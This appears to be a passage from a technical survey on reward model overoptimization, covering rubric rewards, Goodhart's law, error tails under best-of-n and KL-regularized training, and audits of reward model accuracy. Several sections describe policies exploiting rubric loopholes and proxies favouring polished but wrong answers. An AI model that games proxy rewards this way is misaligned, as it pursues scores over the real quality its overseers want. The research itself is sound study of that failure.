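Their solution scores each response with a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for the prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. GPT-4.1 writes the rubric, and a smaller language model checks each response against it. To refine the rubric, GPT-4.1 compares two responses from stronger models and adds or rewrites criteria to tell them apart. In the repeated version, each round compares the two responses that score highest under the current rubric.

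In one example, two answers to a medical question correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric included a criterion about the need for urgent imaging, which only one answer met, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on different versions of the rubrics. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" pairs from 16 leading models. GPT-4.1 judged the trained model's answers against those of Qwen3-8B. The table gives the results for health questions, along with the rubrics' accuracy on a sample of training prompts:

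| Rubrics | Accuracy on stronger responses | Accuracy on weaker responses | Win rate, health | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

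(Accuracies below 50% don't mean that the rubrics were worse than guessing, because ties counted as errors.)

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair is the best test of the theory. The great pair made the rubrics more accurate on stronger responses and less accurate on weaker ones, and the trained model was better. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because adding diversity slightly lowered accuracy on the stronger responses but still improved the trained model. Accuracy at the top therefore can't be the whole explanation.

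GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, which probably favored the refined rubrics. The researchers chose this set-up so that disagreement between writer and judge wouldn't affect the comparison. HealthBench uses criteria from medical experts, so the gains there are better evidence that the answers really improved. Ordinary reward models did not show the same gain. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses to a Bradley–Terry reward model's training data raised the win rate from 26.8% to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score at about 0.30.

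In longer training runs, models trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early, then declined quickly. Repeated refinement with diverse pairs delayed the decline but did not prevent it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports similar overoptimization in another medical experiment with rubric rewards. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

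A rubric can also leave out whole kinds of mistakes. In one experiment from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges using the rubric preferred the trained model to the base model on 85.8% of medical prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the base model on 78.4%. The rubric rewarded complete answers more directly than it penalized long-winded, inaccurate or irrelevant ones. Adding more criteria for completeness would separate the top answers more finely but would not fix this problem.

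Training also changes which responses count as the top. A response in the base policy's top 0.1% may become common after enough training, so a fault once too rare to matter can begin to affect what the policy learns. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore updates the rubrics during training. At each step, a judge model compares the highest-scoring response with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the response has exploited a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a rule that gives zero reward to any response that breaks it. Otherwise, the judge turns the most important quality difference between the two into a sharper criterion.

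Li and colleagues tested their method on two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. It was the only method whose win rate against the GPT-4.1 answers kept improving throughout 300 training steps. The method requires a trustworthy reference answer for every prompt, which may be hard to get once the trained model is better than the model that writes the references.

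## How the distribution of errors changes the outcome

Whether a proxy puts bad responses at the top of its ranking depends on how its errors are distributed. A simple model writes each response's proxy reward as

S = R + ε,

where R is the true reward and ε is an error. A response can get a very high score because it is very good, because its error is very large, or through some of both. Which explanation is most likely depends on how quickly large errors become rare, and on whether bad responses have larger errors than good ones.

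### Selecting for error as well as quality

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call its simplest form regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a high proxy reward also selects for errors that raise it, so the chosen response is usually worse than its score suggests.

Suppose R and ε are independent and Gaussian, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, each contributes half of any given score, so a response with a score of 4 has an expected true reward of 2. Best-of-100 returns a response with an average true reward of 1.77, compared with 2.51 if it selected by true reward. The selected response often isn't the best of the hundred, but its true reward is still far above average.

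If the error is independent of the true reward, selection is never worse than random on average. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof for an optimizer that accepts any response scoring at least *t*. For any fixed error *x*, the accepted responses have a true reward of at least *t* − *x*, so they are on average at least as good as responses in general. Since this holds for every *x*, it holds overall. The same proof works for best-of-*n*, with the highest score among the other responses as the threshold.

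### Which explanation of an extreme score is cheaper

The result's improvement over random depends on the error's tail, meaning how fast the probability of large errors falls. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-*n* has three possible limits as *n* grows, provided the true reward is bounded and the error is independent.

Suppose half of all responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. A response that scores *s* is either good with an error of s − 1 or bad with an error of *s*. The odds that it is good are p(s − 1)/p(s), where *p* is the error's probability density, so they depend on how much rarer an error becomes when it is one unit larger.

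With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, an error of s is e^(s − 1/2) times rarer than an error of s − 1, so each further unit reduces the density by a larger factor than the one before. The Laplace distribution has density proportional to e^(−|x|/b), so with *b* = 1 each further unit makes an error about 2.7 times rarer, whatever its size. With a heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t, this factor approaches 1 as errors grow. For Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, an error of 100 is only 4% rarer than an error of 99.

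| Score | Good responses, Gaussian error | Good responses, Laplace error | Good responses, Student's t error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

As *n* grows, the winning score rises, so best-of-n moves down the table. With Gaussian error, it ends up selecting the best responses. With Laplace error, its results plateau, and with heavy-tailed error, they eventually return to the 50% that a random choice would give.

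For other bounded rewards, the Laplace plateau is

E[R e^(R/b)] / E[e^(R/b)],

with averages taken over the base policy. This is also the expected true reward of ideal KL-regularized training on the true reward itself with β = *b*. Errors on a smaller scale therefore give a higher plateau.

Gui and colleagues also find exactly when independent error is harmless at every *n*. The calibration curve never falls, whatever the distribution of true rewards, if and only if the logarithm of the error's density is concave. Gaussian and Laplace errors meet this condition. For any error distribution that doesn't, there is a true reward with only two possible values for which the curve falls somewhere.

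With heavy-tailed errors, the best *n* can be small. In the example with equal numbers of good and bad responses, the best *n* is 5 when the errors follow a Student's t distribution with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3, and between 22 and 24 with 5. The scale of the errors hardly changes these values. Gaussian errors never cause a decline, but improvement is slow because the share of bad winners falls more slowly than any power of *n*.

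A higher overall correlation between proxy and true reward delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Gui and colleagues simulated true rewards spread evenly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and added Student's t errors with 2.5 degrees of freedom. When the correlation was 0.5, the true reward peaked at *n* = 12 and had fallen by 0.50 at *n* = 512. When it was 0.95, the true reward peaked at *n* = 32 and fell by 0.30. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at *n* = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average. Mixing even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors with Gaussian ones eventually has the same effect.

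*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) summarizes a matching result by El-Mhamdi and Hoang for independent errors, which doesn't require the true reward to be bounded. If the true reward is light-tailed and the error heavy-tailed, selection fails to reach the best outcomes, and the shortfall grows as the error's tail gets heavier. If only the true reward is heavy-tailed, selection works well, because extreme scores then come mostly from extremely good outcomes. If both are heavy-tailed, the result depends on which tail is heavier.

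When the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, the true reward keeps rising as selection on the proxy gets stricter, but its correlation with the proxy among the selected responses goes to zero. In the first Gaussian example, the correlation is 0.71 over all responses and about 0.13 among those with proxy scores above 10. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. A low correlation among top-scoring responses is not a sign of harm by itself, since these responses may have similar proxy scores.

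### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

KL-regularized training responds to the sizes of scores, so heavy tails create a further problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the base policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with both arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

The construction makes extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose a base-policy response scores above *t* with probability 1/t³. A new policy scores above 1,000 one percent of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. This raises the expected proxy reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy. Another policy scores above one million once in 100,000 responses and achieves the same increase with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the probability of scoring above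 *t* were e^(−t) instead, raising the expected proxy reward by 10 would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

The second policy behaves like the base policy 99.999% of the time, so its average true reward hardly changes unless the true reward is also extreme on the remaining responses. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The name is strong for a policy that does about as well as the base policy, but it loses all the benefit of training. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the proxy reward and the KL divergence may instead grow together.

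Light-tailed, independent error is much less harmful. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true reward without limit. The formula for the ideal policy suggests why. It weights each response by

e^(S/β) = e^(R/β) × e^(ε/β).

If the error is independent of the true reward, the factor e^(ε/β) has the same average at every level of true reward, so it cancels. At a given β, the expected true reward is then the same as with no error. The error only moves the policy further from the base policy. In the Gaussian example, a given gain in true reward requires twice as much KL divergence as with a perfect proxy. With heavy-tailed error, the average of e^(ε/β) is infinite, so this argument fails.

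Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice using two language reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the result for Starling on random strings was ambiguous. They also used an optimization method to search for strings that Starling overrates. A policy that gave the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

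These results suggest that the errors were light-tailed too, since heavy-tailed errors would usually make the total score heavy-tailed. But two reward models are a small sample, and neither random sampling nor one search method can rule out rare, extreme scores.

A developer can prevent this failure by replacing the proxy with a bounded function of itself, which can preserve the order of the responses. This doesn't help best-of-n, because the ranking is unchanged and the true reward still returns to the average. It can also distort the goal when the true reward is heavy-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, clipping the reward of a stock-trading system would remove its incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

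Another option is to measure the policy's divergence from the base policy differently. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, which gives more weight than KL divergence to responses whose probability has risen enormously. Under the order-2 version, which is closely related to chi-squared divergence, the two policies in the example are 11.5 and 18.4 nats from the base policy, so raising the threshold now increases the divergence. The paper proves that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits the expected proxy reward.

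### Errors that depend on quality

Real errors probably aren't independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that light-tailed, independent errors should not cause overoptimization, yet earlier experiments with language reward models had observed overoptimization. They think the most likely explanation is that responses with the largest errors tend to be bad.

Some kinds of dependence do no harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a true reward and error that are jointly Gaussian, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. Among responses scoring above a high threshold *m*, the average true reward is close to

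m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This grows with *m* whenever a + c is positive, which is also the condition for the proxy and the true reward to be positively correlated overall. In this model, a positive correlation guarantees that selection helps because the error's average can change with the true reward but its spread can't.

Differences in spread are more dangerous, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 for responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses, so strong selection brings the true reward back to its average of 0. If the error had the same distribution, with standard deviation 2, for every response, selection would raise the true reward without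 limit, so the failure comes from making the proxy perfectly accurate for the best and worst responses.

Selecting by the proxy can also do worse than selecting at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a case in which very bad outcomes have huge errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative. The errors cancel on average, but a high threshold accepts only the bad outcomes whose errors are positive.

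Optimization can favor bad responses even when errors are Gaussian. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error's standard deviation depends on the true reward and is largest at one particular level, the true reward of the response that best-of-n selects converges to that level as *n* grows. Suppose half the responses are good, with a true reward of 1 and an error standard deviation of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0 and an error standard deviation of 1.5. Then 69% of responses that score 2 are good, but only 37% of those that score 4 and under 2% of those that score 6. To score 6, a good response needs an error of 5, which is five standard deviations, while a bad response needs an error of 6, which is only four.

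In a simulation, Gui and colleagues gave the worst responses errors about seven times as large as those of the best. True rewards ran from −1.73 to 1.73, with an average of 0. They scaled the errors to produce six different correlations between proxy and true reward. For the four lowest correlations, the true reward had clearly declined by the time *n* reached 512. The largest decline from the peak was 1.94. Since no peak can exceed 1.73, the true reward in that case had fallen below 0, the average that random selection would give.

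In another of the four cases, the correlation was 0.8 and the proxy ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. The true reward still peaked at *n* = 32 and then fell by at least 0.6. In theory it keeps falling toward −1.73, the worst possible value. When the largest errors were on the best responses instead, the true reward was highest at *n* = 512 for all six correlations.

Heavy-tailed error can be even worse when it depends on the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze a true reward that is never negative and averages 1, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the true reward is small. In one version, responses with a proxy reward above 100 have an average true reward of about 0.0001. Surprisingly, a lighter error tail makes the true reward fall faster in this model, because large errors then come from even worse responses.

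### When wrong answers overtake right ones

For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate the *n* at which the decline begins. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores are Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of *n* scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Using subscripts *c* for correct and *w* for wrong answers, the two maxima are level when

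μ_c + σ_c √(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 ln n).

Solving for *n* gives

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

The formula applies when correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is e², or about 7. It rises to about 260 if the standard deviations differ by 0.3, and to about 270,000 if they differ by 0.2. Small errors in measuring the standard deviations can therefore change the estimate of n* by orders of magnitude.

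The estimate gives a rough scale for the crossover, not the exact best *n*, partly because it ignores how many of the answers are correct. The earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 has an n* of 7. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the success rate rises from 50% to a peak of about 64% at five or six samples, then falls to about 50% at *n* = 64 and about 28% at *n* = 512.

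Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in six reward models, using mathematics and programming problems with 10,000 answers each. Correct answers had the higher mean score in about 89% of cases, and wrong answers often had the larger variance. They then built a stopping rule that doesn't require known correct answers. It fits two Gaussian curves to the scores seen so far, assumes the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers, and stops once *n* passes the estimated n*. With a reward model for which best-of-n accuracy often declined, the rule improved accuracy on the affected problems and reduced computation. It didn't improve accuracy where more samples kept helping, and it can stop too early when wrong answers have the higher mean.

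### What rank correlation reveals about errors

Yano and colleagues show that best-of-2 beats a single answer exactly when pairwise accuracy, the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, is above one half. For large *n*, the outcome of best-of-*n* depends on the tails of the score distributions.

In the example, correct answers outscore wrong ones 71% of the time. Swapping the two standard deviations, so that correct answers have the larger spread, leaves this pairwise accuracy unchanged, but the success rate then approaches 100% instead of 0% as *n* grows. Reducing the wrong answers' standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.3 raises pairwise accuracy only to 73% but moves n* from 7 to about 260. Rank correlation can't distinguish these cases well because few pairs involve extreme scores.

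A high rank correlation is still useful evidence. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, the decline for a given type of error came later and was smaller when the correlation was higher. In their tests of real reward models, six cases had below-average answers at the top of the ranking. All six had pairwise accuracies of 54% or less, so an ordinary accuracy check would have raised suspicion. But the simulated proxy with 82.8% accuracy would have passed. To identify the type of tail, they recommend plotting, on a logarithmic scale, the share of wrong answers that score above each level. If errors are independent of quality, a curve that keeps getting steeper indicates Gaussian-like errors, a straight line indicates a plateau, and a curve that flattens out indicates heavy tails.

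## How well ranking accuracy predicts results in language models

A proxy with high pairwise accuracy can fail badly under strong optimization, but the clearest examples so far were invented or simulated. Experiments with language models are better evidence of how often trained reward models fail this way and whether an accuracy test would help predict it.

### The gold-reward experiments

Collecting human judgments at every stage of optimization would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. In each pair of responses to a written instruction, they always labeled the one this gold model scored higher as the better response. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized GPT-3 models against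 the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. For best-of-n, the standard formula for the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *n* = 1,000 corresponds to 5.9 nats and *n* = 60,000 to 10 nats. The gain in gold reward over the base policy followed a different curve for each optimization method:

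best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial rise in gold reward, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and the gain is 1.25. Halving β doubles the gain but moves the peak to 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. With a good enough proxy, a developer using best-of-n would run out of computing power long before reaching the peak.

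The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. That is much better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they already had. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies withstood more optimization. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve the gold reward at all, while training once on four times as many improved it substantially.

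Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without raising the gold reward, so it worked no better than stopping early. They warn that this last result may depend heavily on the training settings.

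The researchers also used the curves to investigate what kind of error caused the decline. Independent Gaussian errors don't cause one, so they attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

In the same experiments, Gao and colleagues ran an early test of whether a proxy's loss on held-out comparisons predicts its robustness to optimization. They guessed that two proxies with the same loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. They compared gold rewards at *n* = 1,000 and found only weak evidence for this.

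A gold model lets researchers measure how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels, but not whether those labels reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If the gold model shared the annotators' mistake, the experiment would count that behavior as a success. The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture, so they may have made some of the same errors, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they are. The policies weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and the curves may not hold for policies that are.

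### How much a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026 from a simple model of selection. In their model, each possible response has an independent Gaussian true reward with standard deviation σ, and each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability *p*. The developer has *M* comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt, and a KL budget of *K* nats. No policy can then gain more than

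σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

over the base policy.

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first uses a standard inequality for KL divergence, which implies that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive *t*. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ makes this bound σ√(2K). The second counts responses. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. An optimizer can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2*pM* Gaussian draws, for an expected gain of at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

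This bound holds even when every comparison is correct and the proxy ranks every response in its training data perfectly, because the bound depends on how many responses the comparisons cover. Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get fairly close to the bound by comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses and choosing the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. This achieves at least about 71% of the bound when both *K* and the amount of relevant data are large. Noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula give the same rate of growth but a smaller guaranteed gain when data is limited.

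The achievable gain therefore grows slowly with more data. If 1% of responses suit a given prompt and the KL budget is large, 300,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 4.2σ, and 3 million support at most 4.7σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend raising the KL budget in line with ln(pM), so ten times as many comparisons raise the recommended budget by only about 2.3 nats.

To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A small Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 comparisons per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any amount of optimization and fitted it with a straight line in √(ln M), ln M, √M or M. The table gives R², the share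 of the variation that each line explains, for four of the settings:

| Proxy size, labels, optimizer | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noiseless, exponential weights | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

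(The exponential weights are those of the ideal KL-regularized policy, applied to the sampled responses.)

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or √M. The case for √(ln M) over ln M is weaker because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is almost linear in ln M. The two fit equally well for the smallest proxy, but √(ln M) fit better in statistical tests for the larger proxies with noiseless labels.

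The researchers also used the gold reward to find the best amount of optimization for each proxy. A developer who can't observe the true reward may stop too early or too late, so these figures show what the data can support, and a developer may get worse results.

### Accuracy on a test set

Developers usually choose a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on a fixed set of labeled responses. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well this accuracy predicts the resulting policy's performance. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold reward, then divided the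 first policy's gain in gold reward by the second's.

Accuracy on the prompts and responses of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was therefore informative, but policies trained on proxies of similar accuracy could still differ a lot. Wen and colleagues then changed the test set to see what would improve the prediction:

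| Test set for accuracy | Correlation, best-of-n | Correlation, PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench's own responses | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Responses from the model being optimized | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Two new responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Five new responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Using responses from the model being optimized didn't help consistently. Using five responses per prompt instead of two helped slightly, but the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated samples. Five responses also take more work to label. When the researchers held the number of human comparisons fixed, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n, up to a point, but made no significant difference for PPO.

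The rank of the responses mattered more. Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when measured on pairs of a middling and a poor response, and PPO results when measured on pairs of a very good and a middling response. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO optimized the policy more aggressively, so more of its responses ranked near the top. This agrees with the theoretical result that the top of the ranking matters more as optimization gets stronger.

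How well accuracy predicted results also depended on the kind of prompt. For best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on other kinds of prompts had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34 with those results. For PPO, even accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15 with results on mathematics. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompts affect one another during PPO training, which best-of-n avoids because it handles each prompt separately.

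Flipping labels at random is a fairly easy test of accuracy, because the resulting proxies differ mainly in how noisy they are. Reward models from different developers also differ in what they get wrong. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared nine such models, using human votes in place of a gold reward. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the top-scoring response to each prompt with a random lower-ranked one and used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes between the answers of the nine trained models and three models without this training.

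The trained models' ratings ranged from 1,172 to 1,216, and the original model's was 1,178. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. Of the measures Frick and colleagues computed beforehand, pairwise accuracy on human votes best predicted the ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they used each reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompts instead of its average accuracy, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any one category. A reward model's ability to rank 20 existing language models correctly overall barely predicted the ratings.

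With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many measures tends to inflate the correlation. Frick and colleagues also found that RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the ratings, but they had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the scores probably differed too little to be informative.

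Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of reward models in *RewardBench 2*. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They also used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven other tests, which covered mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. The results had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores.

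That result supports accuracy as a guide to best-of-n at moderate *n*. It is only a weak test of accuracy at the top of the ranking, because only about 15% of best-of-16 winners come from the top 1% of responses. The benchmark also resembles best-of-n more closely than an ordinary pairwise test does, because it involves picking one response out of four.

The benchmark was much less useful for PPO. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy, a version of Llama called Tulu 3. The lowest-scoring reward models gave worse results, but suitable ones with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which came from a different branch of the Llama family than the policy, hardly improved it. Results also suffered when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues found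 a similar pattern with other benchmarks. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the high-scoring one directly.

These studies disagree partly because the reward models they compare span different ranges of accuracy. Accuracy is good at separating bad reward models from decent ones, but a difference of a few points between two decent ones is a weak predictor of which will train the better policy. *R-Align* (2026) reports an extreme case with reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, their accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with results after training. A score that also checked whether the reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.95.

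Other researchers have looked for better measures by changing which errors count. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues that many errors hardly affect policy gradient training, such as errors on responses the policy almost never gives and errors in the exact score of a response that the proxy already rates below the policy's average. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, versions of accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm usually predicted results after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but some of the correlations were still weak.

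*Reward Auditor* (2025) instead measures how unreliable a reward model becomes when its inputs are altered. Policies trained with less reliable reward models tended to perform worse under similar alterations, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between unreliability and performance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. In each case, the measure's designers also chose the reward models and the tests, so the correlations can't show which measure is best.

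### An audit of real reward models

None of these benchmarks directly measures the quality of the responses at the top of a proxy's ranking. Gui and colleagues measured it in an October 2026 audit, using data that Frick and colleagues had released. The data contain 32 responses to each prompt from four language models, on five sets of problems with checkable answers. The audit tested 13 reward models on each set, for a total of 65 cases. For each case, the researchers took the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses and subtracted the share among all 32. A negative difference means that the four highest-scoring responses are correct less often than average.

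The difference was negative in six cases, all of them on the MBPP+ programming problems. In four of the six, a single random response was better than best-of-n at every *n* tested above 1. The largest loss was 17 percentage points at *n* = 32. In another case, the reward model Eurus-7B did best at *n* = 2 and had lost 5.9 points by *n* = 32.

The wrong programs at the top of these rankings looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid code, include a description of what the function does, and come with an explanation. Gui and colleagues caution that these are only associations, since they didn't test whether the reward models responded to these features.

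The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The four programs Eurus-7B ranked highest were correct 13 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models also switched between good and bad rankings depending on which model wrote the programs. A reward model may therefore be safe to use with one policy and harmful with another on the same problems, much as Malik and colleagues found for PPO.

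Gui and colleagues then tested whether they could predict where a limit on *n* would help. They split the prompts for each case into two halves, with each language model equally represented. They used one half to choose a limit and the other to test it, then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests in total. The limit clearly improved results in nine of them. The quality of the top four responses predicted these nine with an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for ordinary pairwise accuracy. With only nine successes, this difference is well within the margin of error. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores, which doesn't require correct answers, had an AUROC of 0.355, worse than guessing.

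In this audit, pairwise accuracy alone would have been ample warning about the six failing reward models. Their accuracies were 39% to 54%, because they ranked responses poorly throughout, not just at the top. This is consistent with the theory, which shows that an accurate proxy can rank the top responses badly but not that such proxies are common. The audit suggests that they are uncommon at *n* up to 32. It is much weaker evidence about larger *n*, because the highest-ranked of 32 responses represents roughly the top 3%.

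Gui and colleagues looked further up the ranking with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from a collection called MATH-500, and to each of 1,319 easier problems from GSM8K. A Qwen model wrote the answers and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the declines was statistically clear. The researchers then changed the input. They removed the question, replaced it with a placeholder, or swapped it for a question from another problem. For a reward model called Tulu-3 8B, the results were as follows:

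| Problems and input | Pairwise accuracy | Best *n* | Loss from the peak by *n* = 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 points |
| MATH-500, placeholder and answer | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 points |
| MATH-500, wrong question and answer | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 points |
| MATH-500, answer only | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 points |
| GSM8K, answer only | 56.9% | 4 | 0.2 points |

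Only the 6.0-point loss is statistically clear. It occurred at an accuracy of 58.1%, while the same reward model showed no clear decline on GSM8K at a slightly lower accuracy of 56.9%. The wrong-question test on MATH-500 had an accuracy only three points higher than the answer-only test, but the top 1% of its ranking was 2.3 points better than average, compared with 3.1 points worse in the answer-only test.

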